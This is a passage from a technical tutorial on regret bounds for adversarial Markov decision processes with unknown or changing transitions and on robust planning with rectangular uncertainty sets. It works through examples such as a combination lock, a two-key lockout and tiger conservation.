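$$\bar P(s'\mid s,a)=\frac{M(s,a,s')}{\max\{1,N(s,a)\}}.$$

UC-O-REPS, the algorithm of Rosenberg and Mansour, surrounds this estimate with a confidence set $\mathcal P$. It contains every kernel that satisfies

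$$\sum_{s'}\big|P(s'\mid s,a)-\bar P(s'\mid s,a)\big|\le\sqrt{\frac{2S_{h+1}\ln(KSA/\delta)}{\max\{1,N(s,a)\}}}$$

for all pairs, where $S_{h+1}$ is the number of states at the next step. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the true kernel lies in the set throughout all $K$ episodes. The learner recomputes the set only when the count of some pair has doubled, which happens at most about $SA\log_2 K$ times.

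These sets shrink slowly. In the running example ($H=10$, $A=4$, $K=10{,}000$, $S=100$, with eleven states at each later step) and $\delta=0.01$, the right-hand side is about 2.09 after 100 visits. Two distributions differ by at most 2 in this measure, so the set excludes nothing. For a pair that the learner visits in all 10,000 episodes, the right-hand side falls to 0.21.

### UC-O-REPS

When the kernel is unknown, an occupancy measure has to record the next state as well. Let $q(s,a,s')$ be the probability that the learner visits $s$, takes $a$ and moves to $s'$. The flow constraints now require only that the probability of entering a state equals the probability of leaving it, and that the entries for each step add up to 1. Every nonnegative $q$ that satisfies them describes both a policy and a kernel. The policy comes from the same formula as before, and the kernel is

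$$P^q(s'\mid s,a)=\frac{q(s,a,s')}{\sum_y q(s,a,y)}.$$

The learner requires this kernel to lie in $\mathcal P$. Multiplying the confidence constraint by the denominator $\sum_y q(s,a,y)$ turns it into linear constraints, with extra variables for the absolute values. The permitted measures therefore form a polytope, $\Delta(\mathcal P)$.

In each episode the learner plays the policy induced by its current measure $q_k$, observes its path and the rewards, and updates its counts. It then takes the O-REPS mirror descent step over $\Delta(\mathcal P)$. The learner can play the policy induced by $q_k$ even if the kernel $P_k$ inside $q_k$ is wrong.

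Let $L_k(\pi,P)$ be the expected loss of policy $\pi$ in episode $k$ under kernel $P$. The regret against the comparator $\pi^*$ splits into two parts:

$$\underbrace{\sum_k\big[L_k(\pi_k,P)-L_k(\pi_k,P_k)\big]}_{\text{estimation error}}+\underbrace{\sum_k\big[L_k(\pi_k,P_k)-L_k(\pi^*,P)\big]}_{\text{online regret}}.$$

The O-REPS proof also applies to the online regret, because the comparator's occupancy measure lies in $\Delta(\mathcal P)$ whenever the true kernel lies in $\mathcal P$. This part of the regret is of order $H\sqrt K$, up to logarithmic factors.

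The estimation error is larger. After $n$ visits to a pair, the width of its set is about $\sqrt{S_{h+1}/n}$, ignoring logarithms. Summing $1/\sqrt n$ over $N$ visits gives about $2\sqrt N$. The $S_hA$ pairs at step $h$ share $K$ visits, so the widths at that step add up to at most order $\sqrt{S_hS_{h+1}AK}$. Since $\sqrt{S_hS_{h+1}}$ is at most the average of $S_h$ and $S_{h+1}$, the total over all steps is at most order $S\sqrt{AK}$. An error in one transition can change later rewards by up to $H$, which gives regret of order $HS\sqrt{AK}$.

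In the example this is 200,000, twice the 100,000 that a learner could earn. Even without constants and logarithms, the guarantee is vacuous until $K$ exceeds $S^2A$, which is 40,000 episodes here.

### Optimism and caution with the same set

UC-O-REPS chooses the kernel along with the policy. Mirror descent moves towards measures with low loss, and therefore towards kernels that favour the learner. Rosenberg and Mansour describe this as optimism in the face of uncertainty. A robust planner could start from the same set of kernels, but would evaluate each policy under the worst one.

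Suppose the data so far allow any risk of breaking between 0.2 and 0.5 for the machine in the first section. An optimistic operator plans with 0.2 and runs the machine hard, while a robust operator runs it gently. If the true risk is 0.5, the optimist earns less at first, but each breakdown adds data, and the optimist eventually switches to running the machine gently. If the true risk is 0.2, the robust operator never finds out, because running the machine gently gives no information about running it hard. Optimism therefore suits a learner who can tolerate early mistakes and has many episodes in which to correct them, but it doesn't protect someone who must commit to a policy now.

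### From $S$ to $\sqrt S$ with full information

A learner with an unknown kernel cannot in general achieve regret below order $H\sqrt{SAK}$, even if the rewards never change. The regret bound for UC-O-REPS is larger by a factor of $\sqrt S$, because its proof bounds the estimation error for all value functions at once. For a fixed function $V$ with values between 0 and $H$, the error in the average of $V$ over next states is about $H/\sqrt N$, regardless of the number of next states $S_{h+1}$. If $V$ depends on the same samples as the estimate, the proof must allow for the worst $V$, and the error can be $\sqrt{S_{h+1}}$ times as large.

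With fixed rewards, the standard way around this relies on the learner's value function staying close to the optimal one, which does not depend on the data. That fails when an adversary changes the rewards, because the value function changes every episode and the learner's policy depends on past samples.

Schlisselberg and colleagues deal with this by requiring the algorithm to be downstream-dependent, meaning that its policy at each step depends only on later steps, as VOPO's does. The value function after step $h$ then depends on how often the learner sampled each pair, but not on where the samples at step $h$ led. A technique called Profiles handles the dependence on these counts by grouping the episodes according to a compact record of the data behind their empirical kernels and bounding the error for all possible groups at once.

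Their reduction turns any such algorithm for known transitions into one for unknown transitions. The learner runs it on the empirical kernel as if that were the truth, and adds to each reward the bonus

$$b(s,a)=\min\Big\{\frac{\beta}{\max\{1,N(s,a)\}},\,H\Big\},$$

which makes rarely visited pairs attractive. When a count doubles, the learner updates the kernel and restarts the algorithm. On the empirical kernel, let $\bar W_k^\pi$ be the value of a policy with the bonuses included and $\bar V_k^\pi$ its value without them. The regret in one episode is then

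$$\underbrace{V_k^{\pi^*}-\bar W_k^{\pi^*}}_{\text{failure of optimism}}+\underbrace{\bar W_k^{\pi^*}-\bar W_k^{\pi_k}}_{\text{regret of the inner algorithm}}+\underbrace{\bar W_k^{\pi_k}-\bar V_k^{\pi_k}}_{\text{bonus}}+\underbrace{\bar V_k^{\pi_k}-V_k^{\pi_k}}_{\text{model error}}.$$

Over $K$ episodes, and ignoring logarithms, the failure of optimism costs at most $H^2K/\beta$ and the bonuses cost about $SA\beta$. Choosing $\beta=\sqrt{H^2K/(SA)}$ makes both equal to $H\sqrt{SAK}$. The model error is of the same order, thanks to Profiles. With VOPO as the inner algorithm and about $SA$ restarts, the inner regret is of order

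$$\frac{HSA}{\eta}+\eta H^2K,$$

apart from a further contribution no larger than the bonuses. The best $\eta$ gives $\sqrt{H^3SAK}$. The whole remaining gap of $\sqrt H$ therefore comes from VOPO. A downstream-dependent algorithm with regret $H\sqrt K$ for known transitions would close it.

Tiapkin, Chzhen and Stoltz had also used restarts and Profiles in 2024, with a leading term of $\sqrt{H^6SAK}$. VOPO's variance analysis saves a factor of $\sqrt H$ over their result. VOPO saves another factor of $H$ in how it handles the bonuses, which can make the reward for one step as large as $H+1$. Rescaling such rewards to lie between 0 and 1 multiplies the regret by $H$, but VOPO can use them directly if its learning rate is small enough.

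The table gives the leading terms for full information, without constants or logarithms. The last column gives their values in the running example with $K$ raised to 1,000,000, where the learner can earn at most 10 per episode.

| Result | Leading term | Regret per episode |
|---|---|---|
| UC-O-REPS (2019) | $HS\sqrt{AK}$ | 2.0 |
| Tiapkin, Chzhen and Stoltz (2024) | $\sqrt{H^6SAK}$ | 20 |
| VOPO with the reduction (November 2026) | $\sqrt{H^3SAK}$ | 0.63 |
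| Lower bound | $H\sqrt{SAK}$ | 0.2 |

The newest result looks stronger when only its leading term is considered, because its full bound also has a term of order $H^3S^2A$. In the example, that term is 40 million, while the learner can earn at most 10 million in a million episodes. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the new bound falls below the UC-O-REPS bound only after nearly a billion episodes.

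### Bandit feedback and UOB-REPS

With bandit feedback, O-REPS divides each observed loss by the probability of visiting the state-action pair where it occurred. The learner cannot compute this probability without knowing the transition kernel, so in a second paper from 2019, Rosenberg and Mansour used the probability under their estimated kernel instead. The resulting loss estimates could be too high or too low, and they could prove only a regret rate of $K^{3/4}$.

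Jin, Jin and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Adversarial Markov Decision Processes with Bandit Feedback and Unknown Transition*, made sure that the error goes in a harmless direction. Their algorithm, UOB-REPS, divides by an upper occupancy bound, the largest visit probability that any kernel in the confidence set allows:

$$u_k(s,a)=\max_{\hat P\in\mathcal P}q^{\hat P,\pi_k}(s,a),\qquad \hat\ell_k(s,a)=\frac{\ell_k(s,a)}{u_k(s,a)+\gamma}\ \text{ if the path included }(s,a),$$

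and $\hat\ell_k(s,a)=0$ otherwise. The small constant $\gamma$ keeps the estimates from becoming too large. Suppose the learner visits a pair with probability 0.1, the upper bound is 0.125, and the loss is always 1. Ignoring $\gamma$, the estimate is 8 in one episode out of ten and 0 in the others, which averages 0.8. Pairs about which the learner is unsure thus look better than they are, and this encourages exploration.

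The learner can compute $u_k$ by working backwards. Let $f(x)$ be the largest probability of getting from state $x$ to the state $s$ of interest. It is 1 at $s$, 0 at the other states of the same step, and at earlier steps

$$f(x)=\sum_a\pi_k(a\mid x)\max_{\hat P(\cdot\mid x,a)}\sum_{x'}\hat P(x'\mid x,a)\,f(x').$$

Then $u_k(s,a)=\pi_k(a\mid s)f(s_1)$. The maximum can go inside the sum because the confidence set constrains each state-action pair separately. To compute the maximum, the learner sorts the next states by $f$ and shifts as much probability as the set allows towards those with the highest values. Robust planners use much the same recursion, but with a minimum over expected values instead.

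Let $\hat q_k$ be the measure that mirror descent chooses, $q_k$ the true occupancy measure of $\pi_k$, and $q^*$ that of the comparator. The regret is the sum over episodes of

$$\underbrace{\langle q_k-\hat q_k,\ell_k\rangle}_{\text{estimation error}}+\underbrace{\langle\hat q_k,\ell_k-\hat\ell_k\rangle}_{\text{learner's bias}}+\underbrace{\langle\hat q_k-q^*,\hat\ell_k\rangle}_{\text{online regret}}+\underbrace{\langle q^*,\hat\ell_k-\ell_k\rangle}_{\text{comparator's bias}}.$$

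The estimation error is the same as for UC-O-REPS, and the usual mirror descent argument bounds the online regret. The comparator's bias is at most a small amount, because the estimates are too low on average. Optimism adds to the regret through the learner's bias, which is at most about $\sum_k\sum_{s,a}|u_k(s,a)-q_k(s,a)|+\gamma SAK$.

Bounding this sum takes a tighter confidence set, because the kernel that maximises the visits to one state may differ from the one that maximises the visits to another. Jin and colleagues therefore limit the error for each next state separately, to at most

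$$2\sqrt{\frac{\bar P(s'\mid s,a)\ln(KSA/\delta)}{\max\{1,N(s,a)-1\}}}+\frac{14\ln(KSA/\delta)}{3\max\{1,N(s,a)-1\}},$$

which leaves less room for transitions that the learner has rarely seen. With the older set their proof would give $HS^2\sqrt{AK}$. With the new one it gives $HS\sqrt{AK}$, the same rate as UC-O-REPS has with full information.

This is still the best rate for bandit feedback. Dai and colleagues matched it in 2022 using random perturbations, while the algorithm of Luo and colleagues, which runs a learner in every state, has a rate worse by a factor of $H$. The reduction of November 2026 covers only full information, so a gap of $\sqrt S$ between the best rate and the lower bound remains for bandit feedback.

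### When the kernel changes too

Now the adversary picks a new kernel $P_k$ as well as new rewards in every episode. Schlisselberg, Lancewicki and Mansour (2026), in *Online Learning in MDPs with Partially Adversarial Transitions and Losses*, explain why the methods described so far fail in this setting. By changing the transitions at a single step, the adversary can make a fixed policy reach a state often in some episodes and hardly ever in others. The comparator then has a different occupancy measure in every episode, and the polytope of possible measures changes as well. Running a separate learner in every state does not help, because the argument for that approach requires the comparator's visit probabilities to stay the same across episodes.

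With bandit feedback, no other method can get around this. Tian, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Online Learning in Unknown Markov Games*, proved that for every algorithm there is a sequence of MDPs, with at most two states per step and two actions, on which its hindsight regret is at least of order

$$\min\big\{\sqrt{2^HK},\,K\big\}.$$

Their example is a kind of combination lock. Each step has two states and two actions, each pair labelled 0 and 1. A hidden code of $H$ bits stays the same in all episodes. A 0 in the code means that the right action has the same label as the current state, and a 1 means that it is the other action.

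In every episode the adversary also tosses a coin for each step to decide which of the two states is good. The episode starts in the good or the bad state with equal probability. From a good state, the right action leads to the next good state and the wrong action leads to the next bad state. From a bad state, both actions lead to the next bad state. The learner is rewarded only at the end, receiving 1 with probability $\tfrac12+\varepsilon$ if it ends in the good state and $\tfrac12-\varepsilon$ if it ends in the bad state.

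A policy that follows the code stays in good states whenever it starts in one, so it earns $\tfrac12$ on average. It depends only on the current label and the time, so it is a fixed Markov policy and a valid comparator. A single departure from the code reduces the average to $\tfrac12-\varepsilon$.

The learner sees the labels but not which states are good. Fresh coin tosses decide which states are good, so the next label is 0 or 1 with equal probability whatever the learner does, and the learner's path contains no information about the code. The final reward is only a noisy signal of whether all the actions were right. Each of the $2^H$ possible codes therefore behaves like one arm of a bandit problem in which a single arm is better than the rest by $\varepsilon$. Setting $\varepsilon=\min\{\sqrt{2^H/K},\tfrac14\}$ and applying the standard lower bound for bandits gives the result.

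The learner has to try whole codes here. If the lock's transitions never changed, it could find the code one step at a time, because reaching a dead end would show that the last action was wrong. A 30-step lock has about a billion possible codes, and regret grows in proportion to $K$ until the number of episodes is of that order.

This can happen even when the rules of the environment stay fixed. Tian and colleagues turn the lock into a fixed game against an opponent whose actions the learner cannot see. At each step the opponent has four actions. One keeps the current label and another switches it, whatever the learner does. Under the other two, the learner's action determines the next label, in opposite ways. By choosing among these four actions, the opponent can reproduce every transition of the lock.

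### Too little information or too much computation

With full information, the learner would see the kernel after each episode, so it could read off the code after the first episode. More generally, it could keep a weight for each of the $A^S$ deterministic policies and run an algorithm for expert advice. Its regret would be of order $H\sqrt{SK\ln A}$, which is not exponential in $H$. But as before, there are far too many weights to update.

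*Online Learning in Markov Decision Processes with Adversarially Chosen Transition Probability Distributions*, by Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues, gives evidence that no efficient algorithm achieves low regret in this setting. Its hardness proof constructs MDPs in which such an algorithm could also learn parities with noise. In that problem, the task is to find a hidden subset of bits from examples labeled, with occasional errors, by whether the subset contains an odd number of ones. A modest number of examples determines the answer, but nobody knows how to find it in polynomial time.

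*Learning in Multi-Player Stochastic Games* (2022) strengthens this to NP-hardness, even for episodes of three steps with deterministic transitions. Unless randomised algorithms can solve all NP problems efficiently, no algorithm that runs in polynomial time per episode can have regret polynomial in the number of states and sublinear in $K$. According to *Learning Markov Games with Adversarial Opponents* (2022), the difficulty remains even when the learner knows the rules of the game, sees the opponent's policy after every episode, and knows that the opponent chooses from a list of only about $H$ policies.

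Unlimited computing power could let a learner achieve low regret in these computationally hard problems, but it would not help against the lock with bandit feedback.

### Paying for the amount of change

An adversary that changes the kernel only a little is much less damaging. Jin, Rouyer and colleagues (2023), in *No-Regret Online Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Losses and Transitions*, measure the total change by

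$$C=\min_{P'}\sum_{k=1}^K\sum_{h=1}^H\max_{(s,a)\text{ at step }h}\big\|P_k(\cdot\mid s,a)-P'(\cdot\mid s,a)\big\|_1,$$

the distance of all the kernels from the best single one. It is zero if the kernel never changes and at most $2HK$. Their algorithm has regret of order $\sqrt K+C$, leaving out the dependence on $H$, $S$ and $A$. If the adversary rewrites the whole kernel in 50 of the 10,000 episodes in the running example, $C$ is at most 1,000. In the lock, $C$ is proportional to $HK$, so the bound gives no guarantee there, as the lower bound requires.

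The algorithm is a variant of UOB-REPS. It first widens the confidence set by a term of order $C/N(s,a)$, because tampered episodes may have distorted the counts. This is not enough, because the upper occupancy bound $u_k(s)$ still covers the probability of visiting $s$ under the central kernel $P'$, but not under the kernel $P_k$ that the adversary used in episode $k$. The estimates of the comparator's losses may then be too high by an amount that depends on $C_k/u_k(s)$, where $C_k$ is the change in episode $k$.

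A bonus of about $C_k/u_k(s)$ would shift this error from the comparator's visits to the learner's, as in Luo and colleagues' work, and would add at most $SC$ in total. The learner does not know $C_k$, so Jin, Rouyer and colleagues give the bonuses in advance. They sort the values of $u_k(s)$ into brackets, each covering a factor of two. The bonus is $4H/u_k(s)$ in the first $C/(2H)$ episodes that fall into a bracket, and zero after that. No episode can contribute more than $2H$ to $C$, so these bonuses cover the bracket's total error regardless of when the changes happened.

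This version of the algorithm needs to know $C$, but a further reduction removes the requirement and adds logarithmic factors to the bound. The losses can be completely arbitrary, whereas the bounds in earlier work on corrupted MDPs also grew with the amount of tampering with the losses.

### A few vulnerable steps

The bound is of little use if the adversary controls one state in every episode, such as a vulnerable router in a communication network, because $C$ can then grow in proportion to $K$. Schlisselberg, Lancewicki and Mansour instead assume that the adversary can change the transitions arbitrarily at $\Lambda$ fixed steps of the episode, and that the kernel at the other steps never changes.

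Their idea is to separate what the adversary did from what the policy does. Let a condition $c$ list the state, the action and the next state at each vulnerable step so far. The probability of visiting $(s,a)$ in episode $k$ is then

$$q_k(s,a)=\sum_c\mu(s,a,c)\,\varrho_k(c),$$

where $\varrho_k(c)$ is the product of the adversary's transition probabilities along $c$. The factor $\mu(s,a,c)$ depends only on the policy and the stable steps, so for a fixed policy it is the same in every episode. The learner can run mirror descent on $\mu$, with $\varrho_k(c)\,\ell_k(s,a)$ as the loss.

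The resulting policies depend on what happened at the vulnerable steps, which can help. Suppose the adversary switches unpredictably between two kernels, and the first transition reveals which one is in use but later states do not. A policy that conditions its later actions on the first transition may then get more reward than any Markov policy. So when kernels change, it matters whether the comparator is allowed to use the history.

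Let $n$ be the number of states at each step. The regret against the best history-dependent policy is of order $H\sqrt{Kn^{2\Lambda+1}A^{\Lambda+1}}$, or $H\sqrt{K(nA)^{\Lambda+1}}$ if the vulnerable steps are consecutive. Each additional vulnerable step multiplies the second bound by $\sqrt{nA}$, about 6.6 in the running example. The regret against the best Markov policy, again for consecutive steps, is of order $H\sqrt{Kn^3A^{\Lambda+1}}$, so only the number of actions still has $\Lambda$ in its exponent. If the learner doesn't know which steps are vulnerable, the regret grows like $K^{2/3}$. When every step is vulnerable, the regret is again exponential in $H$. Wang and colleagues showed in 2026 that the best possible rate against history-dependent policies is then $\sqrt{(nA)^HK}$, up to logarithms.

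The alternative is to give up hindsight regret and compare the learner with the best value it could guarantee against any opponent. For this benchmark, Tian and colleagues proved a regret bound of order $K^{2/3}$ with no exponential dependence on $H$, even though the opponent's actions are hidden. *Near-Optimal $\sqrt{K}$-Regret for Online Learning in Uninformed Markov Games* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, November 2026) improved the rate to $\sqrt K$, with an algorithm whose running time is exponential in the number of states.

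## Robust planning with rectangular uncertainty sets

The learners in the last two sections had many episodes in which to improve. A robust planner has to commit to one policy beforehand, and judges it by its return under the worst kernel in the uncertainty set $\mathcal P$. The robust value is the best return that any policy can guarantee:

$$\max_\pi\ \min_{P\in\mathcal P} R(\pi,P).$$

Here $R$ is the discounted return, $\pi$ may depend on the history, and the kernel does not change over time. Grand-Clément proves that an optimal policy exists for every uncertainty set. We assume from here on that the set is closed, so every policy also has a worst-case kernel.

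These can be hard to find, because for an arbitrary set even computing the worst-case return of one given policy can be NP-hard. Rectangular sets avoid this difficulty.

### Two kinds of rectangular set

An uncertainty set is s-rectangular if it is a Cartesian product over the states,

$$\mathcal P=\prod_s \mathcal P_s,$$

where each element $P_s$ of $\mathcal P_s$ gives one distribution over next states for every action in $s$. It is sa-rectangular if it is a product over state-action pairs,

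$$\mathcal P=\prod_{s,a}\mathcal P_{sa},$$

where each $\mathcal P_{sa}$ is a set of distributions over next states. Every sa-rectangular set is also s-rectangular, but not the other way round.

The machine from the first section has a risk of breaking between 0.2 and 0.5 when run hard. Suppose that running it gently also carries a risk, between 0.04 and 0.1. If each risk can take any value in its range regardless of the other, the possible pairs fill a rectangle and the set is sa-rectangular. Now suppose that both risks depend on the quality of the oil, and the gentle risk is always a fifth of the hard one. The possible pairs then form a line segment. The adversary has to choose the two risks together, so the set is s-rectangular but not sa-rectangular. If the oil also affected how soon a broken machine works again, one unknown would link two states and the set would be neither.

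Grand-Clément gives a simple test for s-rectangularity. A set of kernels is s-rectangular exactly when, for any two kernels in the set, it also contains every kernel that matches the first in some states and the second in the rest.

Satia and Lave worked with sa-rectangular sets in 1973, although the name came later. Wiesemann and colleagues introduced the term "s-rectangular" in 2013. The review *Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty* (Ou and Bi, 2024) follows Le Tallec in explaining the difference between the two kinds of set by what the adversary knows. With an sa-rectangular set, the adversary can choose the worst response to each action separately, as if it saw the action before moving. With an s-rectangular set, it may have to choose one element of $\mathcal P_s$ for all the actions together, before it sees which one the planner's random draw selects. The coin toss in the first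 section secured a probability of 0.5 instead of 0.1 against this weaker adversary.

A planner can always replace an s-rectangular set with the smallest sa-rectangular set that contains it. The guarantee would still be valid, but it might be much too low, because the larger set can include combinations that the planner knows are impossible.

### The adversary's own MDP

Suppose the planner fixes a stationary policy $\pi$ and wants to know its worst-case return over an s-rectangular set. The adversary then faces an ordinary MDP. Its action in state $s$ is an element $P_s$ of $\mathcal P_s$, and the process moves to $s'$ with probability $\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)P(s'\mid s,a)$. The adversary may have infinitely many actions, but an optimal one still exists in each state as long as $\mathcal P_s$ is closed.

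The standard theory therefore applies. The adversary has an optimal policy that is stationary and deterministic, and it is optimal from every starting state. Such a policy picks one element of $\mathcal P_s$ for each state, and because $\mathcal P$ is a Cartesian product, these picks together form a kernel in $\mathcal P$. The planner's worst-case value $v^\pi$ is the unique solution of

$$v^\pi(s)=\min_{P_s\in\mathcal P_s}\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\Big[r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,v^\pi(s')\Big].$$

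Without rectangularity, this equation still has a solution, but it might not be the worst-case return of $\pi$. Suppose poor oil makes the machine break more often, while good oil makes repairs slower. Minimising separately in each state would combine poor oil while the machine works with good oil while it is broken. No kernel in the set matches that combination, so the solution would be only a lower bound on the worst-case return.

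### The robust Bellman operator

To find the best policy, the planner adds a maximum over its own choices. For an s-rectangular set, the robust Bellman operator $T$ turns a guess $v$ into a new guess $Tv$ by

$$(Tv)(s)=\max_{\pi(\cdot\mid s)}\ \min_{P_s\in\mathcal P_s}\ \sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\Big[r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s')\Big],$$

where the maximum is over all probability distributions on the actions.

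If the set is sa-rectangular, the adversary can minimise each term of the sum on its own. Each action then has a fixed worst-case value, whatever the probabilities $\pi(a\mid s)$ are. An average of fixed numbers is never greater than the largest of them, so the planner may as well choose a single action:

$$(Tv)(s)=\max_a\Big[r(s,a)+\gamma\min_{p\in\mathcal P_{sa}}\sum_{s'}p(s')\,v(s')\Big].$$

This is the ordinary Bellman equation's right-hand side with a minimum in front of the average over next states.

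In both cases $T$ is a contraction. Let $v$ and $w$ be two guesses and let $d$ be the largest gap between them in any state. The average of $v$ over next states is at most the average of $w$ plus $d$, for every kernel. For every choice of $\pi(\cdot\mid s)$ and $P_s$, the sum in the definition of $T$ is therefore at most $\gamma d$ larger with $v$ than with $w$. Taking a minimum over $P_s$ and then a maximum over $\pi(\cdot\mid s)$ preserves this inequality, so

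$$(Tv)(s)\le (Tw)(s)+\gamma d .$$

Exchanging $v$ and $w$ gives the reverse inequality, so the gap between $Tv$ and $Tw$ is at most $\gamma d$, and $T$ has exactly one fixed point, which we call $v^*$.

We still need to show that $v^*$ is the robust value, and half of this is showing that the planner can guarantee it. Let $\pi^*$ be a policy that, in each state $s$, uses a distribution over actions that attains the maximum in $(Tv^*)(s)$. Then $v^*$ solves the worst-case equation for $\pi^*$ from the previous subsection. That equation has only one solution, so the worst-case value of $\pi^*$ is $v^*(s)$ from every starting state $s$.

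The other half is that no policy can guarantee more, and for this it is enough to find one kernel $P^*$ in the set against which no policy earns more than $v^*$. Suppose the set is sa-rectangular. For each pair $(s,a)$, let $P^*(\cdot\mid s,a)$ be a distribution in $\mathcal P_{sa}$ with the lowest average of $v^*$. Rectangularity ensures that $P^*$ belongs to $\mathcal P$. By construction,

$$v^*(s)=\max_a\Big[r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P^*(s'\mid s,a)\,v^*(s')\Big],$$

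which is the Bellman equation of the ordinary MDP with kernel $P^*$. The best return in that MDP is therefore $v^*$, even for history-dependent policies.

For an s-rectangular set, the adversary's best $P_s$ can depend on the planner's action probabilities, so this construction does not work directly. The minimax theorem supplies the missing step if each $\mathcal P_s$ is convex. The sum in $(Tv^*)(s)$ is linear in $\pi(\cdot\mid s)$ when $P_s$ is fixed, and linear in $P_s$ when $\pi(\cdot\mid s)$ is fixed. The theorem then says that the maximum and the minimum can change places:

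$$v^*(s)=\min_{P_s\in\mathcal P_s}\ \max_a\Big[r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,v^*(s')\Big].$$

Choosing a $P_s$ that attains this minimum in every state gives a kernel $P^*$ with the same Bellman equation as before, and the rest of the argument is unchanged.

Grand-Clément points out that the minimax theorem cannot be applied directly to the whole return $R(\pi,P)$. When an episode passes through several uncertain states, its return involves products of their transition probabilities and products of the planner's action probabilities, so it is generally neither convex in $P$ nor concave in $\pi$. The theorem works for one state at a time, with the value of the next state held fixed, and rectangularity lets us combine the separate answers.

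The proof also shows that the value does not depend on who moves first. If the adversary had to announce its kernel first, it could choose $P^*$, and the planner could still do no better than $v^*$. The pair $(\pi^*,P^*)$ is like an equilibrium of a zero-sum game, since neither side gains by changing its choice alone.

### When the best policy has to randomise

For sa-rectangular sets, there is always an optimal policy that is stationary and deterministic, whether or not the set is convex. For convex s-rectangular sets, there is always a stationary optimal policy, but it may have to be randomised.

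An example adapted from Grand-Clément shows why. Someone locked out of a house has two keys and can try one at each step. Key 1 opens the door with probability $p$ and key 2 with probability $1-p$, independently at each attempt. The adversary may choose any $p$ from 0 to 1. At the moment of the attempt, success is worth 1 with key 1 and 2 with key 2. The discount factor is $1/2$.

Always using key 1 guarantees nothing, because the adversary can set $p=0$. Always using key 2 also guarantees nothing, because of $p=1$. Suppose instead that the person picks key 1 with probability $x$ at every attempt. If $p=1$, the value satisfies $v=x+\tfrac12(1-x)v$, and if $p=0$, it satisfies $v=2(1-x)+\tfrac12xv$. Solving these gives

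$$v=\frac{2x}{1+x}\ \text{ if } p=1,\qquad v=\frac{4(1-x)}{2-x}\ \text{ if } p=0.$$

The worst case over all $p$ is at one of these two ends. The first value increases with $x$ and the second decreases, so the best $x$ makes them equal. They are equal at $x=\sqrt3-1\approx0.73$, where the guarantee is about 0.85.

Randomising helps because any value of $p$ that makes one key worse makes the other better. By mixing the keys in the right proportion, the planner makes its return the same for every $p$. With an sa-rectangular set, both keys could fail at once, so the planner would gain nothing by mixing.

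The adversary's optimal choice is also $p=\sqrt3-1$, which makes the two keys equally good. The optimal $x$ gives a return of 0.85 against every $p$, so every kernel is a worst kernel for this policy. But if the adversary announced $p=1$, the planner would switch to key 1 and get a return of 1. A kernel can therefore be worst for the optimal policy and still let the planner do better if the adversary announces it in advance.

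Grand-Clément shows that if $\mathcal P_s$ has dimension $m$, the planner never needs to mix more than $m+1$ actions in state $s$. Here the adversary chooses one number, so mixing two keys would be enough even if the person had twenty, provided the keys' chances all depended on that number.

Convexity also matters, because without it the best policy may not be stationary, even if the set is s-rectangular. Suppose $p$ must be either 0 or 1, so that one key always works and the other never does. The person can then try key 1 and, if it fails, use key 2. This guarantees a value of 1, either as an immediate reward of 1 or as a reward of 2 discounted by half one step later, and beats every stationary policy. If $p$ can take any value between 0 and 1, a failed attempt no longer reveals which key to use, and alternating the keys earns only 0.8 at $p=0.5$.

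In other non-convex examples, the planner has to remember what happened, not just how many steps have passed. The operator $T$ still gives the best guarantee among stationary policies in these cases. It is the same for a non-convex set and its convex hull, because a linear function has the same minimum on both.

### A tiger population

A conservation group decides every year whether to protect a tiger population from poachers or spend the money elsewhere. If it protects the tigers, the risk of extinction that year is 0.06. If it doesn't, the risk depends on how well the tigers' habitats are connected, which is hard to measure. The group estimates a risk of 0.2 if connectivity is 25% and 0.08 if it is 50%, so it allows for any risk from 0.08 to 0.2. These probabilities come from the infra-Bayesian literature, and we add rewards to make a full planning problem. A surviving population is worth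 1 per year, or 0.65 after paying for protection, and extinction is worth 0 forever. The discount factor is 0.9.

The only uncertain transition belongs to one state and one action, so the set is sa-rectangular. Let $v$ be the value while the tigers survive. If the group always manages,

$$v=0.65+0.9\times0.94\,v,\qquad\text{so}\qquad v=\frac{0.65}{0.154}\approx4.22.$$

If it always does nothing and the risk is $p$,

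$$v=1+0.9(1-p)\,v,\qquad\text{so}\qquad v=\frac{1}{0.1+0.9p}.$$

This is about 5.81 at a risk of 0.08, 4.42 at the midpoint of 0.14, and 3.57 at 0.2. A planner who uses only the interval's midpoint therefore does nothing, while a robust planner manages the population.

To check that managing is optimal among all policies, we can substitute $v=4.22$ into the robust Bellman equation. Extinction is worth less than survival, so the adversary picks the highest risk it can. Managing then gives $0.65+0.846\times4.22$, which is again 4.22, and doing nothing gives $1+0.72\times4.22$, or about 4.04. The larger value is 4.22, as the equation requires.

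It is less clear whether the group should follow this advice. Doing nothing is better whenever the true risk is below about 0.152, which covers three-fifths of the interval. At a risk of 0.2, doing nothing returns 0.65 less than managing, but at 0.08, managing returns 1.59 less than doing nothing. If the group chose the policy with the smaller maximum shortfall, it would do nothing. The robust rule compares only the policies' lowest returns, 4.22 for managing and 3.57 for doing nothing. That is reasonable if the group cares most about avoiding the worst outcome, but the choice then depends entirely on the upper end of the interval, which should be a risk the group considers plausible.

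### Value iteration and policy iteration

Robust value iteration starts from any guess and applies $T$ repeatedly. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$, as in an ordinary MDP. For the tigers, the first six rounds from a guess of zero give the following values for the state in which the population survives. The larger number in each row is the new guess.

| Round | Manage | Do nothing |
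|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.65 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.50 | 1.72 |
| 3 | 2.11 | 2.24 |
| 4 | 2.54 | 2.61 |
| 5 | 2.86 | 2.88 |
| 6 | 3.09 | 3.07 |

After $t$ rounds, the guess is the robust value of the same problem with only $t$ years left. Protecting the tigers is worth the cost only if the group cares about six or more years, because there is then more future to lose. If the group only wants the right policy, it can therefore stop after the sixth round, although the guess is still far from 4.22. The guess comes within 0.01 of 4.22 in round 35. The general bound, which uses only the factor of 0.9 per round, guarantees this by round 58.

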